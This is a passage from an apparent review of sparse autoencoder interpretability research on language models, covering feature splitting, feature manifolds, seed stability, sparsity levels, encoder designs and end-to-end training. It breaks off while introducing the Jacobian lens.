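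Some of the composition comes from the way people train dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, for the widest dictionaries tested, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the directions of a standard dictionary and 42% in those of a Matryoshka dictionary, which has smaller dictionaries nested inside it. As the standard dictionaries grew, their latents shared more structure, while the amount shared by Matryoshka latents stayed about the same.

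Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the dictionary and the meta-SAE together, penalising any latent that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild from others. In GPT-2 large, the best version reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. It also separated some meanings that an ordinary dictionary of the same width had combined, such as "too" in "too hot" and "too" in "me too". But the strongest penalty made the latents more correlated. Levinson suggests that this penalty forced directions apart even where their overlap reflected real structure in the data, and concedes that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

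### Different widths for different tasks

Leask and colleagues also measured how well dictionaries of each width performed on particular tasks. In one test, a classifier had to detect a property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a product review, from the activity of a single latent. The best width varied between the eight data sets, and accuracy didn't rise or fall consistently as the dictionaries grew. In another test, they removed up to 50 latents associated with one category and checked whether a classifier for that category got worse while classifiers for other categories were unaffected. Narrower dictionaries generally did better, though not at every step.

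These results support the group's advice to choose a width that suits the task, but they favour neither reading. A realist would also expect a single latent to detect French better at one width than another, since no dictionary captures the whole list of features and dictionaries of different widths capture different parts of it. The group acknowledges that its methods don't identify canonical units.

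### Latents that recur, split or merely sit nearby

The comparisons so far group together latents that may behave quite differently. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, traced individual examples across dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. They worked with *text embeddings*, in which a model turns a whole text into a single vector. The texts were the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers.

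The astronomy dictionaries contained three distinct patterns:

- A latent for O-type stars, which are very hot and bright, appeared once in every dictionary. The versions had nearly the same direction (all cosines were above 0.98) and fired on much the same abstracts.
- A latent for periodic signals also appeared at every width, but the wider dictionaries had more specific latents near it. One for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, a type of active galaxy, existed only in the widest.
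- A latent for luminous blue variables, or LBVs, appeared at every width too. In the widest dictionary, its neighbours included latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models (LTB) and Lyman-break galaxies (LBG), which have little to do with it or each other. The group suspects that the connection is just the similar abbreviations.

The O-type stars latent is what the finite-set reading predicts. The periodicity latents seem to draw real, finer distinctions, but the general latent survived alongside them, so a wider dictionary doesn't always replace a general latent with more specific ones. The LBV latents show that a new neighbour isn't always the result of a split. An automatic comparison by nearest direction would record LTB and LBG as descendants of a latent about a different subject.

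The group counted the latents in the narrowest dictionary that had a close match, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, in both wider dictionaries. When they allowed 16 active latents per abstract, they found over 1,100, more than a third of that dictionary. The number dropped sharply when they allowed more active latents. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) similarly found that in the early layers of a network that processes molecules, over 80% of a smaller dictionary's latents reappeared in a larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The proportion varied with layer depth.

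O'Neill and colleagues also checked whether latents split in an orderly way. If they did, matching the narrowest dictionary directly to the widest should give the same result as matching them through the middle one. Apart from the latents that recurred unchanged, the two methods usually agreed on only some matches, and sometimes on none, so most of these latents don't form a tree in which each dictionary subdivides the previous one. Width may not be the only cause, because the number of active latents rose with it, from 16 to 64.

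### General latents that come back

The most direct challenge to Leask and colleagues comes from Peng and colleagues, who argue that widening a dictionary far enough undoes splitting. They begin with a theorem, which assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list, that every such combination occurs, that the features' strengths vary freely, and that their directions don't overlap too much. Under these assumptions, no comparable dictionary can reconstruct all the activations exactly with fewer than *K* active latents. Any dictionary with fewer latents than there are features on the list needs at least 2*K* active latents for some activation.

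The theorem excludes composed latents by assuming that strengths vary, which may be only partly true of a real network. The coloured shapes don't meet this assumption, so they aren't a counterexample. Every blue square in that example was equally blue and equally square, which is why the nine composed latents needed only one active latent where the six original features needed two. If the two strengths varied independently, a single direction couldn't reconstruct every blue square.

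Real dictionaries are also inexact and usually too small. The group proves that such a dictionary still recovers the more common features if it is nearly optimal and uses the right number of active latents. Many latents in a narrow dictionary should then reappear in every wider one.

To test this, they trained nine dictionaries, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on each of two large embedding models. They matched latents one-to-one between dictionaries, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 between their directions. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five wider ones.

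This is compatible with the 43% figure for novel latents in GPT-2, even though both studies used the same threshold. Leask and colleagues measured how much of the wide dictionary was new, whereas Peng and colleagues measured how much of the narrow one persisted. A wider dictionary can keep most of the narrow one's latents and still consist largely of new ones. The persistence is evidence for the finite-set reading, but a cosine of 0.7 permits an angle of about 45 degrees, so a "persistent" latent may have changed considerably.

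Some latents disappeared and then came back as the dictionaries got wider. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fired on most words beginning with "a", including 96% of those beginning with "ab". The 2,048-latent dictionary had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and its closest match to a general latent fired on only 24% of "ab" words. In the 131,072-latent dictionary, a general latent fired on 95% of "ab" words, alongside latents for the specific prefixes. The group calls this pattern *mesoscale splitting* because it occurs only at intermediate widths. A researcher who had stopped at 2,048 latents would have wrongly concluded that the general latent had split for good.

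They explain it by the number of latents available for a family of related features, such as a general "pet" feature with "dog" and "cat" beneath it. With one latent, the dictionary learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn all three features separately. Many of the wider dictionary's latents seem cleaner in this way. A single latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary responded to the word "transform", mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy and film franchise, while the widest dictionary had separate latents for them.

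This is consistent with Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent nested inside it. That result depends on a penalty on the latents' strengths, while these dictionaries limit how many latents can be active. The group had let the narrower dictionaries use fewer active latents than the widest one. When they gave all of them the same number, the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared. So too few active latents, and not width alone, may have caused the split.

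A general latent that returns is the strongest evidence here for the finite-set reading, because it is hard to explain if each width is just another equally good way of grouping the same activations. However, the researchers used the widest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true features when they analysed the narrower dictionaries, and a still wider dictionary might split those latents too. They also studied embeddings of whole texts rather than activations inside language models, where they suggest testing the theory next.

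Peng and colleagues think an overly strong sparsity penalty made each San Francisco latent from Claude 3 Sonnet mix one shared San Francisco feature with something more specific. If so, a dictionary that allowed more active latents should have a general San Francisco latent again, and the specific ones should no longer point in similar directions. The prefix latents behaved this way. Their median cosine with each other fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one of 131,072, while the number of active latents doubled. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so only Anthropic can repeat the test on the San Francisco latents.

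## Continuous features covered by many latents

Peng and colleagues' theorem assumes that each feature is a single direction and that only its strength varies. A network might instead represent a quantity such as the time of year as a position on a curve that spans several dimensions. Such a curve, or a similar surface, is called a feature manifold. If networks contain manifolds, splitting may occur because the dictionary covers one continuous quantity with as many latents as are available. This explanation requires neither a long list of fine features nor an appeal to the researcher's interests.

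### Covering a circle

Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius one. A dictionary has *n* latents for it, with evenly spaced directions, and only one of them may fire at a time. If the angle between the point and the nearest direction is φ, the latent does best to fire at strength cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. The worst case is a point halfway between two directions, where the squared error is

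$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{n}\right)$$

If one latent is active at a time and the latents are evenly spaced around a unit circle, the largest squared reconstruction error is 0.25 for 6 latents, 0.067 for 12 and 0.017 for 24. Someone who compared the three dictionaries would see a latent for March and April replaced by one for each month, and then by latents for half-months. Every label would be accurate and the reconstruction would keep improving, but the network would represent the months with the same circle in all three cases.

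Letting two latents fire together removes the error, but the loss still favors splitting. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. But a point midway between two axes needs two latents, and a single latent pointing at it would have a smaller sparsity penalty, as with the blue squares. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves more generally that, unless the usual sparsity penalty is too strong, adding any new direction inside a feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss, even if perpendicular latents already span that subspace.

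The same paper gives a lower bound on the number of latents *N* when too few may fire to span the subspace. For a feature that fills *d* dimensions, with at most *k* latents active on it, keeping the worst error (as a distance) below ε requires

$$N \ge C\,\varepsilon^{-(d-k)/k}$$

where *C* doesn't depend on ε. For the circle, *d* is 2 and *k* is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies the bound by 32.

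### Whether covering pays

A real dictionary has to share its latents among all the network's features, so covering one circle more finely may leave fewer latents for the others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled this trade-off in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assumed that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when *n* latents cover it. If β is larger than α, the dictionary keeps finding new features as it grows. If β is smaller, most of the new latents go to common manifolds. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

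The group also trained real autoencoders on artificial manifolds. Dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered a circle of fixed radius more and more finely. But when the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the dictionaries gained almost nothing from more than about two latents per dimension, probably one each for the positive and negative directions of each axis.

A likely reason is that the encoder compares a weighted sum with a fixed threshold. A latent that fires within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1 will fire within 63 degrees at distance 2 and not at all at distance 0.5, so it can't cover the same arc at every distance. Dorrell's limit of one latent per ray has no encoder, so it gives no such stopping point. Michaud and colleagues think real features do vary in strength, and they consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't take up most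 of a dictionary. They also found few live latents with nearly identical neighbours in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, though they leave the question open.

### Days, months and twelve separate features

The best-known evidence for manifolds in language models comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped dictionary latents that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they found three groups whose rebuilt activations formed circles, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century.

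Two ordinary features plotted together can also fill a plane, so the researchers needed a definition that excluded such pairs. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift separates it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. If a place's latitude and longitude are independent, or if different breeds of dog never occur together, they would not count as a single multi-dimensional feature. Of 1,000 groups of latents, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined measure of irreducibility.

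To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the activation's point on the circle to the position for a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the day that the model uses in this task. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

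These interventions don't establish that the positions between two days mean anything, though Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They concede that their definition of a multi-dimensional feature is purely statistical, and that they found few other such features they could interpret.

A circle of months can also come from twelve ordinary features, one per month. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress twelve features whose correlations ran in a cycle, so that each tended to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoders arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, they arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, they gave each feature a direction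 perpendicular to all the others.

The same thing happened with real text. The group recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus and trained a network to compress those records into 1,000 dimensions. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the directions for the month words formed a circle. The overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

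On this account there is a definite list of twelve month features, and a dictionary that used 24 latents for months would have too many. The finite-set reading could therefore be compatible with the circle. However, the experiment differs from a language model in an important way, because several months can be present in a passage at once, whereas a single month token names only one.

Prieto and colleagues suggest how to distinguish *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity. If a shape follows the pattern in which its members occur together, it probably consists of presence-coding features. If it appears without these correlations, the network has probably learned a quantity. In one of their tests, a network learned to give the direction from one American city to another, and no pair of cities occurred more than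 once. Its representations of the cities contained a map. Keeping only the directions in the representations that encoded the map's coordinates gave 93% accuracy, compared with 98% for the full network. Removing them reduced accuracy to 22%.

### Seven states on a ring

For days of the week, newer evidence favours separate states. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved activations along it. When they did this at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At a late layer, the output changed smoothly, which they attribute to the layer being close to the output, where activations affect the predictions fairly directly.

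They also looked for something that points between days on the ring might represent. Clock times moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation towards the ring's centre, not around it. In natural text, the context shifted all seven days together, and the activations fell into seven clusters once the researchers subtracted that shift.

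If the network has seven states, the circle calculation stops at seven latents, because seven well-placed directions leave no error. Gupta and colleagues caution that this may not extend beyond days of the week. The names of the days are seven separate tokens, which accounts for part of the step pattern, and a concept with only seven values is especially likely to have discrete states. They leave colour, which varies continuously, for later work.

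### Counting characters

Position in a line of text is a better example of a continuous quantity. Much of the text that models are trained on has a fixed line width, so to predict a line break a model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions.

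Ten latents covered the curve. Each fired over a range of counts, and these ranges overlapped and grew wider as the count rose. Usually two latents were active at a given position. Together the ten reconstructed the 150 averages well, though the reconstructed curve had slight kinks near each latent's direction. It would be odd to say that the network has ten count features. It would be odder to say that it has 150, because classifiers trained to read the count from the activations were typically off by about five characters.

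The network also uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer seriously harmed the network's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the position for one count with the position for another changed whether the network broke the line. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads respond strongly when the end of the line is near. Describing this with latents would take many separate interactions between them, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax".

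However, wider dictionaries did not cover the curve more finely. Dictionaries of three sizes had latents with very similar ranges, and the group thinks the start of the line may anchor them. The splitting they did see also involved line width. Three latents all fired at roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one did so at any line width, another mainly on long lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line. So the circle calculation fails to predict what wider dictionaries do in the clearest example of a manifold in a language model.

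### Latents in groups

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can handle a manifold. In *compact capture*, a small fixed set of latents, no larger than the dimension of the manifold's subspace, reconstructs every point. In *shattering*, different latents cover different parts of the manifold and hardly overlap, as in the circle calculation. In *dilution*, the latents overlap but no small set can reconstruct every point. On artificial data, a dictionary went from shattering to compact capture to dilution as the researchers let more latents fire.

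They then trained five autoencoder designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well the best few latents could rebuild manifolds for quantities such as temperature, colour and the year. Accuracy kept improving until they used many more latents than the manifolds have dimensions, so the dictionaries did not seem to capture the manifolds compactly. On the year manifold, most dictionaries had some latents that fired every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. Splitting in a trained dictionary is therefore messier than a set of latents spaced evenly along a curve.

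Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the company behind much of this work, compares latents to the blind men in the proverb who each touch a different part of an elephant. A perspectival realist would similarly say that each latent in a dictionary gives an accurate but partial view of one real thing. But this assumes that there is one underlying thing, and twelve separate month features would also give a set of related latents with a circle running through them.

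Latents from a split rarely fire together, so it is hard to find the group without knowing the manifold in advance. Bhalla and colleagues estimated how much the firing of each latent raises or lowers the probability that another fires, controlling for the other latents, and grouped those with strong positive or negative links. This recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, along with one they hadn't been looking for, which tracked imprecision in scientific measurements. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents by similarity of direction, but that method failed to separate three known manifolds in a test. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping after training a workaround.

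*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* builds the groups in from the start with a method called SASA, which replaces single latents with blocks of several directions and limits the number of active blocks instead of active latents. In Mistral 7B, the largest contributions to the representation of months came from twelve latents in an ordinary dictionary but from two blocks in SASA, one of which contained the complete ring of months in order. In GPT-2, researchers could tell which member of a family (which weekday, for example) a text mentioned 86% of the time from one block of six directions, compared with 69% from up to six latents of the best ordinary dictionary. The blocks preserved slightly less of the model's predictive performance, 98.7% compared with 99.6% or more, and were harder to describe in words.

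Researchers still have to choose the number and size of the blocks. One GPT-2 block responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a separate region. That could be one feature about time or four features packed into one block, so the question raised by splitting also applies to blocks.

### Is the manifold the robust phenomenon?

A manifold that stayed in place while the latents covering it changed would be a much better candidate for Massimi's modally robust phenomenon than any latent. The character count manifold comes closest. Dictionaries, averages over labelled text and trained classifiers all point to the same curve, and interventions confirm that the model relies on it. But the curve has not yet been shown to persist when its latents change, because the main latents stayed the same too.

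Interventions on the weekday plane also work outside the layer where it was found. Engels and colleagues located the plane with a dictionary for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and intervening on it still worked at layer 6. A plane they had fitted at layer 8 without the dictionary, using the days named in the prompts, had almost no effect at layer 6. But Gupta and colleagues' results mean that only the plane and the seven positions in it are robust. The researchers drew the curve between those positions themselves. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". For now, the evidence for small subspaces is much stronger than the evidence for continuous curves inside them.

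The boundaries of a manifold also depend on which prompts the researchers choose. Prompts that differ only in temperature tend to trace out a temperature curve. The definition of irreducibility has a similar weakness, because it depends on statistical independence in a particular body of text. For example, a line's character count can never exceed its width, so the two are not independent, and under a strict reading they might count as one feature even though the network has to compare them.

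The finite-set reading can still hold. Engels and colleagues propose a version in which the set consists of irreducible features of one or more dimensions. A network could then have a definite number of features but no definite number of latents. A continuous circle could be covered by 12 latents or 24, and neither number would be the correct one. If this view is right, two dictionaries with different latents should still cover the same subspaces, which researchers can test with dictionaries of the same width.

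## Choices other than width that change a dictionary

Two dictionaries of the same width, trained on the same activations, can differ because training starts from random weights. Researchers also choose how many latents may fire, how the encoder selects them, which text supplies the activations and what the dictionary has to reproduce. All of these choices are part of the vantage point, but only some reflect what anyone wants to know.

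### Random seeds

A computer generates the starting weights from a number called the *seed*. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so a good dictionary ought to come out about the same with any seed. Leask and colleagues found an encouraging 94% match between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, but larger dictionaries match less well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents from different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. In dictionaries of 131,072 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

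Part of the gap comes from the type of autoencoder. Leask and colleagues penalised the total activation of the latents, as in the original method, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK. When Paulo and Belrose tried the original method on GPT-2, dictionaries trained from different seeds agreed more. With TopK, agreement rose with longer training but fell as they added latents or let more latents be active at once.

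The finite-set reading, on which wider dictionaries should converge on one list of features, could still be right even though the effect of width seems to count against it. The latents that fired least often were mostly ones that no other run found, and wider dictionaries presumably have more rare latents. At least one of the unmatched latents was interpretable. It fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a one-line description of it predicted its firing well. The closest latent in the other dictionary had a cosine of 0.10 with it and fired on short fragments inside longer words.

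In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. If every latent had the same 75% chance of reappearing, almost none would reach either extreme.

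Removing some stable latents from the reconstruction worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to spelling, capitals or punctuation.

The best evidence that the stable latents reflect the network comes from a control experiment, in which the group repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights and the share of stable latents collapsed. Automatic descriptions of the untrained network's latents still scored well, so a convincing description is much weaker evidence than reappearance.

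### Rotating within a plane

Individual latents may differ between training runs even when the subspace they span stays the same. Suppose the network uses a plane, and a dictionary covers it with three latents at 120 degrees to one another. Every point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. If another run learns the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees, they cover the plane just as well. Each new latent is then 60 degrees from the nearest old ones, a cosine of 0.5, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

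Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in unrelated directions and 20 confined to one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds nearly always learned matching latents for the 80, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2 itself, the evidence for shared subspaces is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The unstable latents do lie in a similar region from run to run, since a classifier trained to spot them by direction in one dictionary did about as well on another. But the region has an effective dimension (a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills) of 59 to 65% of the layer's 768, or roughly 450 to 500. Stable latents fill about 80%. Sharing a region this large is much weaker evidence than sharing a plane would be. The group says that its results support one mechanism for instability but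 do not prove that every unstable latent arises that way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that the starting weights will matter less for agreement on subspaces than for agreement on single directions.

A shared seed can also make dictionaries agree too much. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, the team's widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group match latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Researchers who apply Massimi's test of robustness to dictionaries should therefore check that the dictionaries' starting weights were independent.

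### Too few active latents

Researchers often treat the choice of L0 as a matter of taste, a tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a right value and that most dictionaries have an L0 below it. In one of their experiments, they planted 50 features at right angles to each other. The features fired in correlated patterns, with an average of 11 active per sample. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

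The cause is much the same as in feature hedging, except that the dictionary has too few active latents rather than too few latents overall. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry contains some "minus Harry Potter".

Reconstruction error is again lower for the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five at a time, had 4.88. In a smaller experiment with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started training from the correct features with an L0 of 1.8, and the latents still moved away from them.

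When L0 is set below its true value, the correct dictionary is provably not even a local optimum, so training leads away from it whatever the seed. This is a problem for treating agreement across seeds as a sign of truth, because different runs could learn the same wrong latents.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the researchers measured how much the latents' directions overlap. Mixing makes unrelated latents point in similar directions, and in the toy data the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 under 100.

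This estimate is rough. For one Gemma layer, the overlap stayed almost flat over a long range of L0 values above 200. In another layer, at an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so no single value may suit every latent. The estimate is much stronger evidence that an L0 of 20 is too low than that 200 is right. But if there is a right range, a dictionary with an L0 far below it contains errors, and calling it another perspective on the network would be too generous.

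### Assumptions in the encoder

The *architecture* of a sparse autoencoder, chiefly the rule the encoder uses to pick latents, also builds in assumptions. TopK builds in the assumption that every token has the same number of features. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, so the number can vary between tokens. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. Hindupur and colleagues (2025), whose work Dorrell cites, study how such constraints determine which concepts an autoencoder can extract.

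Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (penalty on strength) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
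| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The original design gives the most reproducible latents and the worst reconstructions. TopK gives the least reproducible latents, although it recovered planted features far better than the other designs tested in Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment. TopK dictionaries also become less stable as more latents fire, so if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that L0 should be much higher than usual, correcting a TopK dictionary's L0 may make it less reproducible. Stability is a useful sign that a latent reflects something in the network, but it would be a mistake to choose a design by maximising it.

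Most designs don't let a latent's activation go negative, which also affects how many latents a single quantity gets. Dorrell reports that Sun and colleagues (2025) found latents active on 10 to 50% of tokens in dictionaries for Gemma 2, and that these came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed negative activations. This fits Dorrell's result that data along a single line need at most two latents. With a very small sparsity penalty, one is enough if the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of the tokens. A researcher who counted latents would therefore find one feature or two depending on whether activations can be negative and how often the quantity is above its minimum.

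### French, German and code

Most dictionaries for language models are trained on web text, including the GPT-2 dictionary that met Dorrell's condition on nested latents. That dictionary also met the condition on English Wikipedia, but some pairs of latents did not meet it on French and German Wikipedia or on code.

The failures show that a label such as "beaches" describes a latent's behavior on a particular kind of text. With the network and dictionary unchanged, one latent fired on French loanwords in English web text but fired widely on French Wikipedia. There it fired every time a latent for words like "as" fired, so the "as" latent became its child. Another latent fired on islands and beaches in web text but inside nested indentation in code.

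Dorrell also applied the dictionary to other layers of GPT-2 and found more violations the farther a layer was from the one it was trained on. These tests show that the web-text dictionary isn't optimal elsewhere, but not what a dictionary trained on French would contain or how many latents the two would share.

A finite-set theorist can say that the network has features for French that web text seldom activates, so a dictionary trained on web text misses them. Training on all kinds of text would help, but the researcher would still have to decide how much of each to include, and with limited width the loss favours whatever is common in the mixture. Using text connected to the network can make that decision less arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia dictionaries on the corpus that Pythia itself learned from. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Cho and colleagues (2025) in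 which dictionaries trained on text the model had generated agreed better across seeds.

### Interests, limits and chance

On the interest-relative reading, the right list of features depends on somebody's purpose. Differences between seeds can't support that reading because they are due to chance, and nobody has a purpose that one seed serves and another doesn't. A defender might reply that if several lists score equally well on the loss, only our purposes can choose between them. But a tie in the loss doesn't show that the network has no single correct list. In the experiment with 20 features in a plane, training had no consistent way to choose among many sets of latents, yet there was still one correct list because the experimenters had written it.

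An L0 that is too low, a ban on negative activations and training that stops too early are limits of the instrument. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Someone who can only look at them, weigh them and pick them up can't tell them apart, but someone with a magnet can. What people can find out depends on how they can interact with the filings, but the magnetised one was magnetised all along. Similarly, a dictionary that mixes French poetry with "minus Harry Potter" has a defect that better settings could fix. A researcher might reasonably prefer a low L0 because a short list of latents is easier to read. That could justify using the dictionary, but it wouldn't make the mixed latents features of the network.

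The choices of text and layer reflect researchers' interests more plainly. Someone who wants to know how a model writes code should train a dictionary on code, and a colleague who studies its French should use a different one. Both could be right, but their interests decide which question they are asking, and everybody could still get the same answer about which features the model uses on code. The interest-relative reading is a much stronger claim. It would gain real support if two researchers with the same text, the same layer and a sound L0 had good reason to keep different lists of features because they had different aims.

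The training target, which the dictionary has to reproduce, is harder to classify. It is usually the activation itself, and the loss weights each part of the activation only by its size, though the model's later layers may not use every part.

### Matching the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what the dictionary is trained to match. Ordinary, or *local*, dictionaries only have to match the activation at their own layer. The paper's *end-to-end* method inserts the dictionary's output into GPT-2 in place of the real activation, runs the rest of the model, and trains the dictionary to make the final predictions match the original ones. A second version also has to match the activations in later layers.

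The researchers compared one dictionary of each type at layer 6, chosen to harm the model's predictions by similar amounts. The local dictionary needed 69 active latents per token and had about 26,000 latents in use. The end-to-end dictionary needed 28 per token and had about 22,000 in use, and the version that also matched later layers needed 37 and had about 15,000. Latents in the local dictionary were also closer in direction to their nearest neighbours, which suggests more splitting.

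Some of the splits disappeared in the version that matched later layers. The local dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by", "goes by" and "step-by-step", while the corresponding latents in the other dictionary fired on "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. The local dictionary also had 67 latents that predicted words for opening a new sentence, and the other had three. One of the 67 favoured "Additionally" after full stops in technical writing, and another favoured "Then" after full stops in recipes. The model's predictions depend on that difference, so perhaps the other dictionary represented the type of text with separate latents, as the composition hypothesis would predict. But training on the output doesn't simply produce a coarser list, since the local dictionary had two latents for the marker that separates documents and the other had 48.

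The most striking difference was at layer 10, where the local dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents with no common subject and the version that matched later layers had two latents in the same region. All 593 pointed partly away from the direction along which the activations varied most. Much of that variation came from the first token of each text, where the activations are extreme.

Braun and colleagues then replaced the component along this direction at every other position with its value from a different text. The model's predictions hardly changed, and they changed less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variation. So the local dictionary was reproducing something large that the rest of the model barely uses. The 593 latents were not necessarily all wasted, because some were individually interpretable and they only partly shared this orientation.

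The dictionaries trained only to match the output, however, had quite different latents when trained from different seeds, whereas local dictionaries and those that also matched later layers were similar across seeds. Reconstructions from the output-only dictionaries also led to activations in later layers that were much further from the originals. Many different sets of latents can evidently produce the same predictions through different computations in the later layers, and matching those layers as well ruled out most of these alternatives.

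### Directions from effects on the output

A newer method gets its directions from the later layers without training a dictionary. The Jacobian lens, or *J-lens*, comes from Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would change the activation in the final layer, and average the result:

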